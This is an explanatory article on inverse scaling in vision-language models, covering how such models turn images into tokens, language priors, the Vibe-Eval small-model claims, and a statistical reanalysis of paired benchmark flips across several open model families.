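# Inverse scaling in vision-language models: why small models sometimes answer visual questions that the largest get wrong

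## How does a vision-language model work, and what would it mean for a larger one to do worse?

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes an image and some text and answers in text. For example, a user can photograph a receipt and ask for the total. Developers usually release these models in families of several sizes, with broadly the same design and training recipe. The larger models in a family answer more questions correctly on most tests, but they cost more to run. On some questions, though, a small model gives the right answer when a large one doesn't. When this looks like more than luck, researchers call it inverse scaling, a term borrowed from work on text-only models.

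We need to know something about the parts of a vision-language model, and which part grows in larger versions, to tell whether a larger model did worse by chance and, if not, why.

### From pixels to an answer

A vision-language model uses three parts to answer a question such as "What colour is this banana?" about a 448-by-448-pixel photograph. The vision encoder turns the photograph into a list of vectors (a vector is an ordered list of numbers). The connector, a small network, converts those vectors into inputs that the language model can use. The language model, which developers have usually already trained on a lot of text, then processes the image and question together and generates the answer.

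The encoder first cuts the picture into square patches. In InternVL, a family of open models from Shanghai AI Laboratory that Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *InternVL*, each patch is 14 pixels wide, so the photograph, at 448 by 448 pixels, becomes a grid of 32 by 32, or 1,024 patches. Each patch holds 196 pixels with three colour values apiece, or 588 numbers. The encoder maps these numbers to a vector, adds information about the patch's position, and passes all 1,024 vectors through a stack of layers in which every vector picks up information from the others. By the end, the vector for a patch in the middle of the banana also reflects the outline, the stalk and the table underneath. This mixing takes a lot of computation, which grows with the square of the number of patches, as *FlexiViT* (2022) explains, so patches half as wide mean four times as many patches and sixteen times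 the computation.

A thousand vectors is also a lot for a language model to process, so InternVL merges them first. Each two-by-two block of neighbouring vectors becomes one vector, which shrinks the grid to 16 by 16. *InternVL3.5* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports the same count for a recent version of the family, with 1,024 vectors before the merge and 256 after it. The merge itself loses no information, because the model lays the four vectors end to end. The connector then converts each of these long vectors to the length that the language model takes as input.

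The results are called image tokens. A token is one unit of a language model's input. In text, a token is a word or piece of a word, which the model also represents as a vector, so an image token is just another vector in the sequence.

Other families differ in the details. LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, resizes every picture to 336 by 336 pixels and passes on all 576 vectors unmerged, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, which *PixelPrune* (2026) uses as its example, cuts the picture into 16-pixel patches and merges each two-by-two block into one token, so the banana would take 196 tokens. Bigger pictures need more. According to *How Far Are We to GPT-4V?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), InternVL 1.5 resizes an image of 800 by 1,300 pixels to 896 by 1,344, cuts it into six tiles of 448 by 448, and adds a thumbnail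 of the whole scene. The six tiles and the thumbnail take 256 tokens each, so the image takes 1,792 tokens, while the question may be only ten words long.

The language model now has the image tokens and the question in one sequence. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one, picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats until the answer is complete. Training works on the same principle. For each text token *x*ᵢ in the training data, Wang and colleagues compute the penalty

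−log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)

which is small when the model gave the correct token a high probability. The earlier tokens may come from text or from an image, but the penalty applies to text tokens only. The image therefore matters in training to the extent that it helps to predict the next word. Where the preceding words already predict it well, the image has little left to contribute.

### Which number grows

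Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a model's size usually means how many it has in total. The InternVL3.5 models range from 1.1 billion to 240.7 billion parameters. Most of that growth is in the language model. Between the 1B and 14B versions, the language model grows from 0.8 to 14.8 billion parameters, while the vision encoder stays at 0.3 billion. Comparing a small vision-language model with a large one is therefore, to a great extent, comparing their language models.

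A model's total parameter count can mislead, because not every model uses all its parameters at once. A dense model uses all of them for each token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative sub-networks and a router that picks a few of them for each token; the parameters used are its active parameters. InternVL3.5-30B-A3B has 30.8 billion parameters in total and about 3 billion active ones. Compared with the dense 14B model in the same family, it is about twice the size by total count but about a fifth of the size by active count. If the 14B model does better on some task, the result is inverse scaling by total count but nothing unusual by active count. Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, order models by total parameters and then repeat their analysis on dense models alone, which is a sensible precaution.

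Models in the same family also rarely differ only in size. Saxena and colleagues list the language model, the encoder, the training data and image processing among the possible differences. For example, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) show in *Expanding Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models* that the 4B version of InternVL2.5 contains a Qwen2.5 language model from Alibaba, while the 8B version contains an InternLM2.5 model from Shanghai. A drop in accuracy from the 4B to the 8B version could come from the different language model rather than the larger size.

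### What scaling laws predict

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to measurements in order to predict how a model's error falls as the model or its training data grows. Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, start from the best-known version:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*L* is the average penalty per token after training, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the error that remains however large *N* and *D* become, and *A*, *B*, α and β are positive constants. If α were 0.3, each doubling of the parameters would reduce the middle term by about 19 per cent. Zhao and colleagues use a formula of the same form for vision-language models, but *L* becomes the share of questions that the model gets wrong, *N* counts only the language model's parameters, and the number of image tokens replaces *D*.

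The terms can only shrink as *N* grows, so the formula cannot represent a larger model that does worse. That is usually harmless for its purpose, since *L* is an average. Imagine a test of 1,000 questions on which the larger model corrects 100 of the smaller one's mistakes and makes 40 new ones. Accuracy rises by six points, which hides the new mistakes. They may be scattered at random, or they may all be on one kind of question, such as reading clocks. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for text models, where average loss can follow a smooth curve while single tasks improve, level off or get worse.

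Inverse scaling means that performance on a task falls as models grow. In U-shaped scaling, performance first falls and then rises. Testing only the smaller half of the range cannot distinguish the two, because performance falls there in both cases. On some text-only tasks from a contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize, performance did rise again when researchers tested larger models. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, also distinguish tasks with noisy results, tasks with no trend, and tasks on which performance stays flat and then jumps.

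Saxena and colleagues use a looser definition, under which a category of questions shows inverse scaling for a pair of models if the smaller one scores higher on it, whatever the other sizes in the family do. This is reasonable to measure, but it is a much weaker condition than a fall in scores across the whole range of sizes.

### One prompt, one category, or every size

Much of the confusion about inverse scaling comes from running together three claims that need different evidence.

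Comparing two models' answers can show that a small model beat a large one on a particular prompt, but it provides almost no evidence about the effect of size. A program that picks at random will get about 25 right out of 100 four-option multiple-choice questions that a large model got wrong. So anyone who collects a large model's failures and tries small models on them should expect the small models to get some right.

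Chance in training also affects which questions a model answers correctly. *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) compared text models of identical size that differed only in the random seed of their final training stage. The models disagreed on about 8 per cent of questions, although their overall accuracy was nearly the same. The paper therefore defines accuracy on a single question as the share of retrained copies that answer it correctly, and Zhong and colleagues trained 50 copies of each size to estimate it. Few laboratories could afford to do that with a model of 240 billion parameters. Rewording the question or shuffling the answer options is a cheap partial check, but it doesn't measure the variation that comes from training.

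Judging which of two models is better at a category of question, such as counting objects or comparing two views of a room, requires both models' answers to many questions of that kind. A flip is a question that one model answers correctly and the other wrongly. The smaller model's net advantage is the number of flips it wins minus the number it loses. Suppose it wins eight and loses three, for a net advantage of five. If each flip were a fair coin toss, the smaller model would still win at least eight of the eleven about 11 per cent of the time. This result is weak evidence for a category picked in advance, and no evidence for the best of a hundred categories, because around eleven of them would look that good by chance.

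The strongest claim is that accuracy falls steadily from the smallest model to the largest. Showing this takes more than two models. If accuracies differed only through noise, three sizes would line up in descending order one time in six, and five sizes one time in 120. The evidence is therefore much stronger when it covers more sizes. Repeating the test in a second model family also matters a great deal, because many other things change along with size in the first. Even a consistent decline covers only the sizes tested, and accuracy may rise again in the next larger model, making the trend U-shaped.

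Padlewski, Bain and colleagues (2024), in *Vibe-Eval*, noticed small models solving individual prompts that the leading models of the day had failed, and suggested that such models "might exhibit an inverse scaling law" for some types of tasks. The suggestion goes further than the observation, because it covers whole categories of task and the word "law" implies a trend across model sizes.

### The blue banana

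If a photograph is edited so that only the banana is recoloured blue, a model asked what colour the banana is may still answer "yellow". *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) uses this as its standard example of a language prior, the tendency to give the answer that is usual in the world or in text, whatever the image shows. "Yellow" is the prior answer for bananas. One simple way to find a model's prior answer is to ask the question without the image. Researchers can call the response the blind answer.

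On an ordinary photograph, the prior answer and the correct answer are the same. A model that answers "yellow" for a yellow banana may have used the picture, the word "banana", or both, and its score is the same in each case. A counterfactual image is altered so that the correct answer differs from the prior answer and the two can be told apart. *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) made such images in bulk. It took pictures of objects in their normal colours, asked a model which colours were likely for each object, chose a replacement from the five least likely common colours, and edited the picture to match. It avoided swaps such as red for orange, where people could reasonably disagree about what the picture showed.

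The correct answer depends on the wording of the question as well as the picture. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) includes a condition that shows the model a blue strawberry but asks what colour strawberries usually are, so the answer from the language prior is correct. An error on a counterfactual image also doesn't prove that the language prior caused it. The model may not have recognised the object, or it may fail to use the unusual fact in any form. *VLind-Bench* (2024) checks for the second possibility by supplying a written description of the strange scene along with the image. If the text says the banana is blue and the model still gives the usual answer, ignoring the image is not its only problem.

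The prior is usually useful. A blurred or half-hidden banana is very probably yellow, and a larger language model, which captures such regularities better, should be more accurate on ordinary photographs. But if those regularities also outweighed the image more often in larger models when the banana was blue, the same cause could raise a model family's average accuracy with size while lowering its accuracy on counterfactual images.

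## Who first reported small models beating the largest, and how much does the report show?

The idea that larger models rely more on language than on the picture goes back at least to May 2024, when Reka, a company that builds vision-language models, released the Vibe-Eval benchmark. Padlewski and colleagues saw two small models, Reka Edge with 7 billion parameters and Idefics-2 with 8 billion, solve some of the benchmark's hardest prompts. Four leading models failed on those prompts: Reka's own Core, OpenAI's GPT-4V, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus.

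The paper reports that small models beat the largest on a "nontrivial subset" of the hard prompts. In Reka's announcement of the benchmark, Padlewski and colleagues put it more strongly, writing that inverse scaling "occurs quite a bit, anecdotally" and guessing that it is slightly more common in vision-language models than in text-only ones. Neither document gives a count.

The authors give their explanation in one sentence of an appendix, where they "speculate that larger VLMs [vision-language models] have stronger language bias" and add that this "could mean that the vision modality is heavily undertrained". These are two separate guesses, one about how large models behave when a picture conflicts with the answer they would predict without it, and the other about how developers trained them. The authors illustrate the guesses with two example prompts but don't measure either effect.

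### A hard set built on one model's failures

Vibe-Eval has 269 prompts, each with an image, a question or task, and a reference answer. Reka's staff wrote them all, mostly around their own photographs and screenshots, so that the prompts were unlikely to be in any model's training data. The writers had no difficulty target for 169 "normal" prompts, but each of the other 100 had to make Reka Core give a partly or wholly wrong answer.

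The team adopted that rule because Core and GPT-4V had solved most of the early prompts, which left little room to tell strong models apart. Reka was also most interested in Core's failures. According to the announcement, the failures of some other frontier models guided the choice as well.

The team then collected one answer per prompt from each of 13 models and had Reka Core grade them. Core receives the question, the answer and the reference, but not the image, and gives a mark from 1 to 5. In one of the paper's examples, Core said a pair of scissors was 20 centimetres long. The scissors lay between the 113 and 130 centimetre marks of a tape measure, so their length was about 17 centimetres. Core gave its own answer a 2, partly as credit for trying to use the tape.

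Because of this partial credit, a model's score is not the percentage of prompts it solved. Core failed every hard prompt when the prompts were being written, yet it scores 38.2 per cent on the hard set. We also can't work out from Edge's 32.2 per cent how many prompts Edge solved.

The scores do show how the models compare overall. The last two columns give each model's lead over Reka Edge in points, calculated from the paper's scores.

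| Model | Normal prompts (%) | Hard prompts (%) | Lead over Edge, normal | Lead over Edge, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64.8 | 53.0 | 11.7 | 20.8 |
| GPT-4V | 64.9 | 46.0 | 11.8 | 13.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 59.2 | 41.8 | 6.1 | 9.6 |
| Reka Core | 62.8 | 38.2 | 9.7 | 6.0 |
| Reka Edge | 53.1 | 32.2 | – | – |
| Idefics-2 | 44.6 | 32.2 | −8.5 | 0.0 |

All four large models beat both small ones on the hard set as a whole. If hard prompts tended to favour small models, the large models' leads over Edge should shrink there. Only Core's does, and the hard prompts had to be ones that Core failed. The comparison with Idefics-2 is less clear, because GPT-4V's lead over it falls from 20.3 points to 13.8 and Opus's from 14.6 to 9.6. One possible reason is that Edge comes from the same maker as Core and may share its weaknesses, so prompts aimed at Core would hurt Edge more than Idefics-2.

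Human ratings showed a similar pattern. Reka collected about 20,000 pairwise preferences from paid annotators and converted them into Elo ratings. On normal prompts, Core rated 180 points above Edge, which on the usual Elo scale means Core should win about 74 per cent of decisive comparisons. On hard prompts the gap was 22 points, or about 53 per cent. Choosing prompts that Core had failed therefore removed nearly all of its lead over the much smaller Edge, while GPT-4V still led Edge by 237 points on the same prompts.

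Technical experts from the authors' own team also graded answers to the hard prompts. They were much harsher, and most of the models scored about equally low. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4V still scored clearly higher than the rest.

### The blue hat and the chance curve

The overall scores can't rule out a real reversal on particular kinds of prompt, so the two published examples deserve a closer look.

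The first is a photograph taken in what seems to be a toy shop, with the question "what colour is my hat (im sitting on the bear)". The hat is blue. Core and GPT-4V answered black. Opus described a large brown teddy bear with a small yellow toy bird on its head, wearing a red hat, and added that it could not identify any humans in the picture. Idefics-2 answered "Blue." Edge also got the colour right, in a garbled sentence about the hat "you are sitting on the bear".

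Language bias may explain why the large models answered "black", which is a reasonable guess for a hat that a model can't make out. But hats come in many colours, so the bias towards black must be far weaker than the bias towards yellow for a banana. The paper also doesn't report the models' answers without the photograph, so we can't tell whether black is their usual guess or whether they picked up something dark in the image.

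Opus's answer fits the guess even less well. Nothing in ordinary text would make a toy bird in a red hat on top of a bear a likely answer. Opus's error began with the person rather than the colour of the hat. It probably misread a small part of the picture or described the wrong object. It may also have avoided describing a person in a photograph, since developers often train models not to identify people, although the question asked only about a hat.

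The second example is much better evidence. It shows a precision-recall plot, a standard way to compare search methods, such as programs that pick out videos of barking dogs. Precision is the share of a program's picks that are correct, and recall is the share of all the barking-dog videos that it finds. Picking more videos usually raises recall and lowers precision, and the plot shows this trade-off as a curve. A better method has more area under its curve.

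The plot has three curves, labeled "audiovisual", "visual" and "chance". The "chance" curve has the most area under it, "visual" has slightly less, and "audiovisual" runs flat at low precision. This is the reverse of the expected order, because sound and pictures together should beat pictures alone, and both should beat random guessing.

When the prompt asked for a ranking from best to worst, three large models from different makers (Core, GPT-4V and Gemini 1.5 Pro) all gave the order expected from prior knowledge, which contradicts the plot. GPT-4V even matched each method to a line colour, so it apparently picked up some of the plot's details but still ranked the methods wrongly. Edge and Idefics-2 both gave the order that the curves show.

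However, the plot's labels may be mixed up. A method that guesses at random has the same precision however many items it picks, so its curve should be flat, and low if the items are rare. The "audiovisual" curve looks like this. If the labels are wrong, the large models' ranking could be right about the methods themselves. It would still be a wrong reading of the plot, and Core's answer includes the explicit claim that the audiovisual method has the largest area under its curve. The most useful answer would have given the order shown and pointed out that the labels look wrong.

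The small models may have got it right because they know less about what "chance" means in such a plot and so had no expectation to overcome, as the authors' guess implies. They may also have been lucky. Three methods can be put in six orders, so a model that ordered them at random would be right one time in six, and two such models would both be right one time in 36. But the authors picked this example out of 100 hard prompts because the small models had solved it, so those odds are only weak evidence against luck.

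Neither example is much evidence for or against the other half of the guess. A model can misrank the curves because its vision encoder represented them poorly, or because its language model failed to use a good representation of them. The paper doesn't report how much visual training any of the 13 models had.

### Size, maker and year

The four large models and the two small ones differ in much more than size. They come from five makers, which used different training data and prepared images differently. The makers of the large models did not publish parameter counts. Only one large model and one small model in the claim, Core and Edge, come from the same company.

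The full results include some fairer comparisons. Anthropic's three Claude 3 models, from largest to smallest, scored 41.8, 39.7 and 38.5 per cent on the hard prompts. The 34-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.6 scored 39.9, against 35.3 for the 7-billion version. The only smaller model to beat a larger one from the same developer was Reka's mid-sized Flash, which scored 39.2, one point more than Core. Core led Flash by 2.9 points on the normal prompts, which were not chosen for Core's failures.

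The first Idefics has 80 billion parameters and scored 38.3 per cent on the normal prompts, while the 8-billion Idefics-2 scored 44.6. Idefics-2 is the newer model, and better design and training can easily outweigh a tenfold difference in size, so a chart of score against size would misleadingly suggest strong inverse scaling.

Later scores for Google's models follow the same pattern. For the technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google used Gemini as the judge instead of Reka Core, so its scores aren't comparable with Reka's. In Google's table, the larger Pro beat the lighter Flash in both generations that included them, by 55.9 per cent to 52.3 for Gemini 1.5 and by 67.2 to 65.4 for Gemini 2.5. Among the 2.0 models, Flash scored 55.4 and the still lighter Flash-Lite 51.5. A lighter model beat a heavier one only when it came from a newer generation, as when Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 9.5 points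 higher than Gemini 1.5 Pro.

These seem to be the most recent scores from any leading developer. Google DeepMind lists 67.2 per cent on its page for Gemini 2.5 Pro and leaves the rival models' cells blank. LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, lists only eight models on its Vibe-Eval leaderboard, all with scores from their own developers. A June 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro is at the top. So the published scores are well over a year behind the best models of late 2026.

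All these figures are averages, so finding reversals on individual questions would take a paired comparison of two models' answers across a whole benchmark.

### How many wins would luck produce?

Choosing prompts that a large model has failed can by itself produce many wins for another model, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose two models each solve 30 per cent of the questions people write, and whether one solves a question doesn't depend on whether the other does. If someone collects 100 questions that the first model failed, the second will solve about 30 of them and the first none. If they had collected the second model's failures instead, the first would have won by the same margin.

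The claim about Vibe-Eval is a bit more demanding, because all four large models had to fail. We can extend the illustration to cover that. Take 100 prompts that Core failed, and let each of the other three large models solve 30 per cent. All three will fail on

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343

or about 34 of the 100. Now let the two small models be only half as good, solving 15 per cent each. The probability that at least one of them solves a given prompt is

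1 − 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.28

so at least one small model would succeed on nine or ten of those 34 prompts. That could pass for a nontrivial subset, and it would arise with no inverse scaling at all, from small models that are much worse than the large ones.

The figure of nine or ten is not a forecast for Vibe-Eval, because real models tend to fail on the same questions, some of which are hard for all of them. In the illustration, the large models all fail on 34 prompts, whereas Padlewski and colleagues report that more than half of the hard set consists of prompts that every frontier model failed. The small models probably do unusually badly on those prompts too. Luck and selection would still produce some wins for the small models, and without a published count we can't say whether they won more often than luck and selection would explain.

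The benchmark's design also makes it hard to look for a pattern in the small models' wins. Its prompts were deliberately not sorted into types, so that the people writing them could follow their own ideas. Prompts about a hat in a toy shop and a precision-recall plot, for example, don't obviously belong to the same type.

### One attempt or eight

Each model in Vibe-Eval answered each prompt once, at a temperature of zero, which means that it always chose the most probable next token. This makes answers more repeatable but hides how close a model came to answering differently. A model that gives "black" a probability of 41 per cent and "blue" 40 per cent gets the hat wrong, as does a model that gives "blue" almost no probability, but a slightly different wording of the question might change the first model's answer.

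*Visual Harnesses Are Compositional Generalizers*, a study from the AI company Prime Intellect, shows how much a single attempt can understate what a model can do. 杨 (2026) described its results in October 2026 in *研究提出 Visual Harness 视觉框架*, an article for the Chinese technology site DoNews. The researchers tested four of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 4, 9, 27 and 397 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. They used the benchmark from *WorldBench*, by Yin, Krishnakumar and colleagues, which has 2,000 questions about a deliberately wide range of images. They recorded how often each model was right on one attempt and how often it was right at least once in eight.

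Among the Qwen models, success on one attempt rose with size, while success within eight attempts stayed roughly flat. The larger models were more reliable, but they solved few questions that the smaller ones couldn't. 杨 gives no figures for the Qwen models, so it is hard to tell how much the eight-attempt results varied. The 27-billion-parameter model also belongs to a later release than the other three.

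At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Luna answered 57.1 per cent of the questions correctly on a single attempt and 75.4 per cent correctly at least once in eight attempts. It therefore missed 42.9 per cent on a single attempt, and more than two-fifths of those errors (18.3 points) were on questions that it answered correctly on another try.

This makes wins on single prompts much less surprising. Suppose a large model answers a question correctly on 70 per cent of attempts and a small one on 40 per cent. If each tries once, the probability that only the small model is right is 0.4 × 0.3, or 12 per cent. Over 100 such questions, we would expect the small model to win about 12 and the large one 42, although the large model is better at every one of them. A report of only the small model's 12 wins could look like persuasive evidence of inverse scaling. Within eight attempts, both models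 would almost always answer correctly at least once, with a probability of 98 per cent for the small model and more than 99.9 per cent for the large one.

Despite the flat results over eight attempts, there might well be a group of questions that only the small model can solve, because two models could each solve three-quarters of the questions but differ on which ones. Allowing eight attempts also rewards guessing, especially on questions with few plausible answers, such as the colour of a hat. A small model with more varied answers could benefit from this more than a large one that repeats the same mistake.

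If a large model ranks "chance" last because of a strong prior that chance must be worst, it should repeat the mistake on nearly every attempt. Three separately developed models gave the same answer about the plot, which suggests such a prior, although repeated runs would be better evidence.

The hat example may be related to another of Prime Intellect's findings. The researchers gave the models tools to crop, enlarge and measure parts of an image, because turning a whole picture into tokens can lose fine detail. With these tools, the Qwen models solved more questions within eight attempts, but their single-attempt success stayed level or fell slightly because they often used the tools badly. GPT-6 Luna improved on both measures at its highest reasoning setting, to 63.5 per cent on one attempt and 82.4 per cent within eight. Looking closer evidently helps models with some questions they otherwise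 get wrong, and a question about a small figure on top of a giant teddy bear seems likely to be one of them.

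## How often do larger models lose on standard visual benchmarks?

Larger vision-language models lose to smaller ones on some kinds of question, but not often. In October 2026, Saxena and colleagues published the kind of paired comparison that Vibe-Eval lacked. They put the same 29,386 questions to 19 open models and compared every two sizes in each family, one kind of question at a time. The smaller model was clearly ahead in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6 per cent. Luck can explain most of those wins, and in some of the most lopsided, the small model was probably guessing.

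### Counting flips

The models belong to four families: Qwen3-VL (six sizes), InternVL3.5 (eight), Google's Gemma 3 (three) and Molmo 2 from the Allen Institute for AI (two). Pairing each model with every other size in the same family gives 47 pairs. The questions come from eight public benchmarks, which divide them into subtasks such as "Jigsaw" or "Organic Chemistry". Of these subtasks, 222 have at least 20 questions, so comparing every pair on each one gives 10,434 comparisons.

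All the models had to answer directly, without reasoning first, and always chose the most probable next token. For each pair and subtask, Saxena and colleagues calculate the smaller model's net advantage,

Net = FlipInv − FlipNorm

where FlipInv is the number of flips that the smaller model wins and FlipNorm the number that it loses. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, drop out of it, so Net divided by the number of questions is exactly the gap in accuracy. A comparison counts as a case of inverse scaling if the subtask has at least 20 questions and Net is at least 5. That is a gap of 25 points on a subtask with 20 questions, but less than half a point on one with 1,162.

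The table shows where the cases occur. The last column comes from a later experiment in which the models reasoned step by step before answering.

| Benchmark | Content | Comparisons | Cases | Share (%) | Cases left with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK | visual perception, often across several images | 658 | 95 | 14.4 | 40 |
| MMT-Bench | wide mix of visual tasks | 1,504 | 87 | 5.8 | 22 |
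| MME | yes-or-no questions | 658 | 35 | 5.3 | 17 |
| MMBench | general perception and reasoning | 282 | 14 | 5.0 | 1 |
| MMMU | university subjects | 5,076 | 115 | 2.3 | 9 |
| AI2D | science diagrams | 611 | 9 | 1.5 | 3 |
| MathVista | mathematics with figures | 235 | 3 | 1.3 | 2 |
| ScienceQA | school science | 1,410 | 17 | 1.2 | 2 |

The larger model was ahead in 74.8 per cent of all comparisons. It led by five or more flips in 5,000 of them, about 13 times as often as the smaller model did.

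BLINK has by far the highest share of cases, probably in part because it is difficult. *BLINK* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) collects 14 tasks that people can mostly solve at a glance, such as judging which of two points is closer to the camera. People got 95.7 per cent right. GPT-4V, the best model tested, got 51.3 per cent, only 13 points better than random guessing. Today's models do better, but some of the tasks are still very hard for them, and two models that are both guessing will often score several questions apart. On 133 questions with two options each, one guesser beats another by five or more about 29 per cent of the time. Such a pair has a good chance of counting as a case, although neither model can do the task.

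### From 375 cases to 16

Saxena and colleagues use McNemar's exact test to see how easily chance could produce a given net advantage. The test treats each flip as a fair coin toss and gives the probability that the smaller model would win at least as many flips as it did.

Take Qwen3-VL 4B against Qwen3-VL 30B-A3B on Jigsaw, a BLINK subtask about finding the missing piece of a picture. The smaller model won 45 flips and lost 9. The probability of at least 45 heads in 54 tosses is

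*p* = [C(54, 45) + C(54, 46) + … + C(54, 54)] / 2⁵⁴ ≈ 0.0000004

where C(54, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the 54 flips. That is about 4 in 10 million. On MMMU's Calculus questions, Qwen3-VL 4B won 23 flips against the 8B model and lost 15. This also counts as a case, since Net is 8, but the probability of at least 23 heads in 38 tosses is about 0.13. A fair coin would do that roughly one time in eight.

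Of the 375 cases, 133 have a *p* below 0.05, the usual threshold for a single test. A comparison with a net advantage below 5 can't reach that threshold, so these 133 are the only ones among all 10,434 comparisons that do. With that many tests, chance alone could produce up to about 520 such results even if size made no difference.

The study therefore also applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false alarms to about 5 per cent of the results that it accepts. It ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest and looks for the last one that is no greater than

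0.05 × rank / number of tests

Every comparison up to that rank passes. With 375 as the number of tests, 54 comparisons pass. With all 10,434, only 16 pass, and the cut-off at rank 16 is about 0.00008. The second figure is more reliable because the 375 are the comparisons in which the smaller model did best, and correcting for them alone ignores the thousands of others that could also have favored the smaller model by chance. The same correction in the other direction leaves 2,478 comparisons in which the larger model is significantly better.

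Applying the cut-off to the published flip counts shows which 16 cases pass. They come down to ten failures, each by one larger model on one subtask:

| Larger model | Subtask | Smaller models that beat it (flips won–lost) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 30B-A3B | Jigsaw (BLINK) | 4B (45–9) |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | Jigsaw (BLINK) | 4B (44–11) |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | Multi-view Reasoning (BLINK) | 8B (38–8), 2B (37–8) |
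| Qwen3-VL 235B-A22B | Autonomous Driving (MMT-Bench) | 30B-A3B (23–0), 8B (18–1), 32B (17–1) |
| InternVL3.5 30B-A3B | Forensic Detection (BLINK) | 2B (30–0), 4B (29–0), 14B (29–0), 8B (28–0) |
| InternVL3.5 30B-A3B | Cross-Image Matching (MMT-Bench) | 14B (21–2) |
| InternVL3.5 14B | Celebrity (MME) | 8B (31–6) |
| Gemma 3 27B | Basic Economic Principles (ScienceQA) | 4B (31–3) |
| Gemma 3 27B | Particle Motion and Energy (ScienceQA) | 12B (18–0) |
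| Molmo 2 8B | Jigsaw (BLINK) | 4B (43–12) |

Some of the 359 remaining cases may well be real reversals too, since a small subtask can't easily produce a *p*-value this low. But any one of them is weak evidence, as the MMMU subject Mechanics of Materials shows. On the 29 questions about this subject in the smaller of MMMU's two question sets, InternVL3.5 38B scored 62.1 per cent and the 241B model 27.6 per cent, with ten flips in the smaller model's favour and none in the larger's. The larger set has 364 questions on the subject, and no InternVL pair reaches even a net advantage of five on them. Similarly, the 8B model leads the 14B in Music by 22.9 points on 35 questions but by 3.3 points on 334.

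### Size by total and active parameters

Some of the reversals look stranger than they are because the models are ordered by total parameters. In 6 of the 16 strongest cases, the larger model is a mixture-of-experts model with fewer active parameters than the smaller one. For example, Qwen3-VL 30B-A3B has about 3 billion active parameters, while the 4B model that beat it at Jigsaw has 4 billion.

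Mixture-of-experts models don't explain the whole pattern, though. Dense models alone form 25 pairs, which produce 193 cases in 5,550 comparisons, or 3.5 per cent, almost the same rate as before. Requiring the larger model to have at least twice the active parameters leaves 239 cases in 8,214 comparisons, or 2.9 per cent.

These cases are much rarer when the difference in size is greatest. In 666 comparisons between the smallest and largest models of the three families with more than two sizes, the smaller model wins by five or more only 9 times. Qwen3-VL 2B beats the 235B model in four of these, and Gemma 3 4B beats the 27B in five. InternVL3.5, whose largest model is more than 200 times the size of its smallest, has none.

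There is hardly any evidence here for the strongest form of inverse scaling, a steady fall in accuracy from the smallest model to the largest. Saxena and colleagues find that in 87 per cent of the affected subtasks, counted separately for each model family, accuracy both rises and falls as models get larger. They compare this to the U-shaped curves found in text-only models, but many of the curves in their own data have several peaks. Either noise or differences in training between one size and the next would produce that shape.

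### The same subtask in several families

If something about the task makes larger models do worse, they should lose on the same subtasks in different model families. Thirteen subtasks have at least one such case in three or more of the four families. Five are from BLINK: Multi-view Reasoning, Jigsaw, Forensic Detection, Object Localization and Relative Reflectance. The other eight range from Organic Chemistry to recognising emotions.

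Some overlap would occur by chance. In the published lists, 54 of the 222 subtasks have a case in Qwen3-VL, 76 in InternVL3.5, 21 in Gemma 3 and 20 in Molmo 2. If the families' cases fell on subtasks independently, about four subtasks would appear in three or more lists, compared with the thirteen that do. But the number expected by chance is probably higher than four, because this estimate treats all subtasks alike, and some reach the threshold more easily, either because they have more questions or because the models are guessing.

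Multi-view Reasoning, which has 133 questions about whether a camera moved left or right, is the only subtask with cases in all four families. Molmo 2 4B alone was right on 73 questions and the 8B model alone was right on 58, so the two gave opposite answers to 131 of the 133, while both scored close to 50 per cent. The simplest explanation is that one model almost always answered "left" and the other almost always "right", and that one of these answers happened to be correct more often. In InternVL3.5, the 1B and 2B models disagreed on 116 questions. Gemma 3's two cases are small, with the smaller model ahead by nine questions to two in one and fourteen to seven in the other. Only Qwen3-VL provides strong evidence that a larger model did something other than guess, and its behaviour was stranger than the loss of a skill.

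### Worse than guessing

Qwen3-VL 8B beat the 32B model on Multi-view Reasoning by more than 20 points. Saxena and colleagues later reran this pair, along with several other strong BLINK cases, and this time published the two accuracies, 51.9 per cent for the 8B model and 24.1 per cent for the 32B model. Guessing between two options gives 50 per cent, so the small model showed no sign of being able to do the task. The large model was wrong about three times in four, which would be almost impossible by chance on 133 questions.

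A model needs some information about the right answer to be wrong that reliably. Reversing all of the 32B model's answers would give a score of 76 per cent, far better than the 8B model's. The large model seems to have detected which way things moved between the two pictures, then turned this into the wrong word.

One possible cause is confusion between camera movement and image movement. When a camera on a tripod turns right, everything in the picture shifts left. But Fu and colleagues took these picture pairs from videos of single objects, and people filming an object often walk around it and keep it in the middle of the frame. If they step right and turn back towards the object, the background shifts right. A model that applied the tripod rule to the background would repeatedly get the direction wrong.

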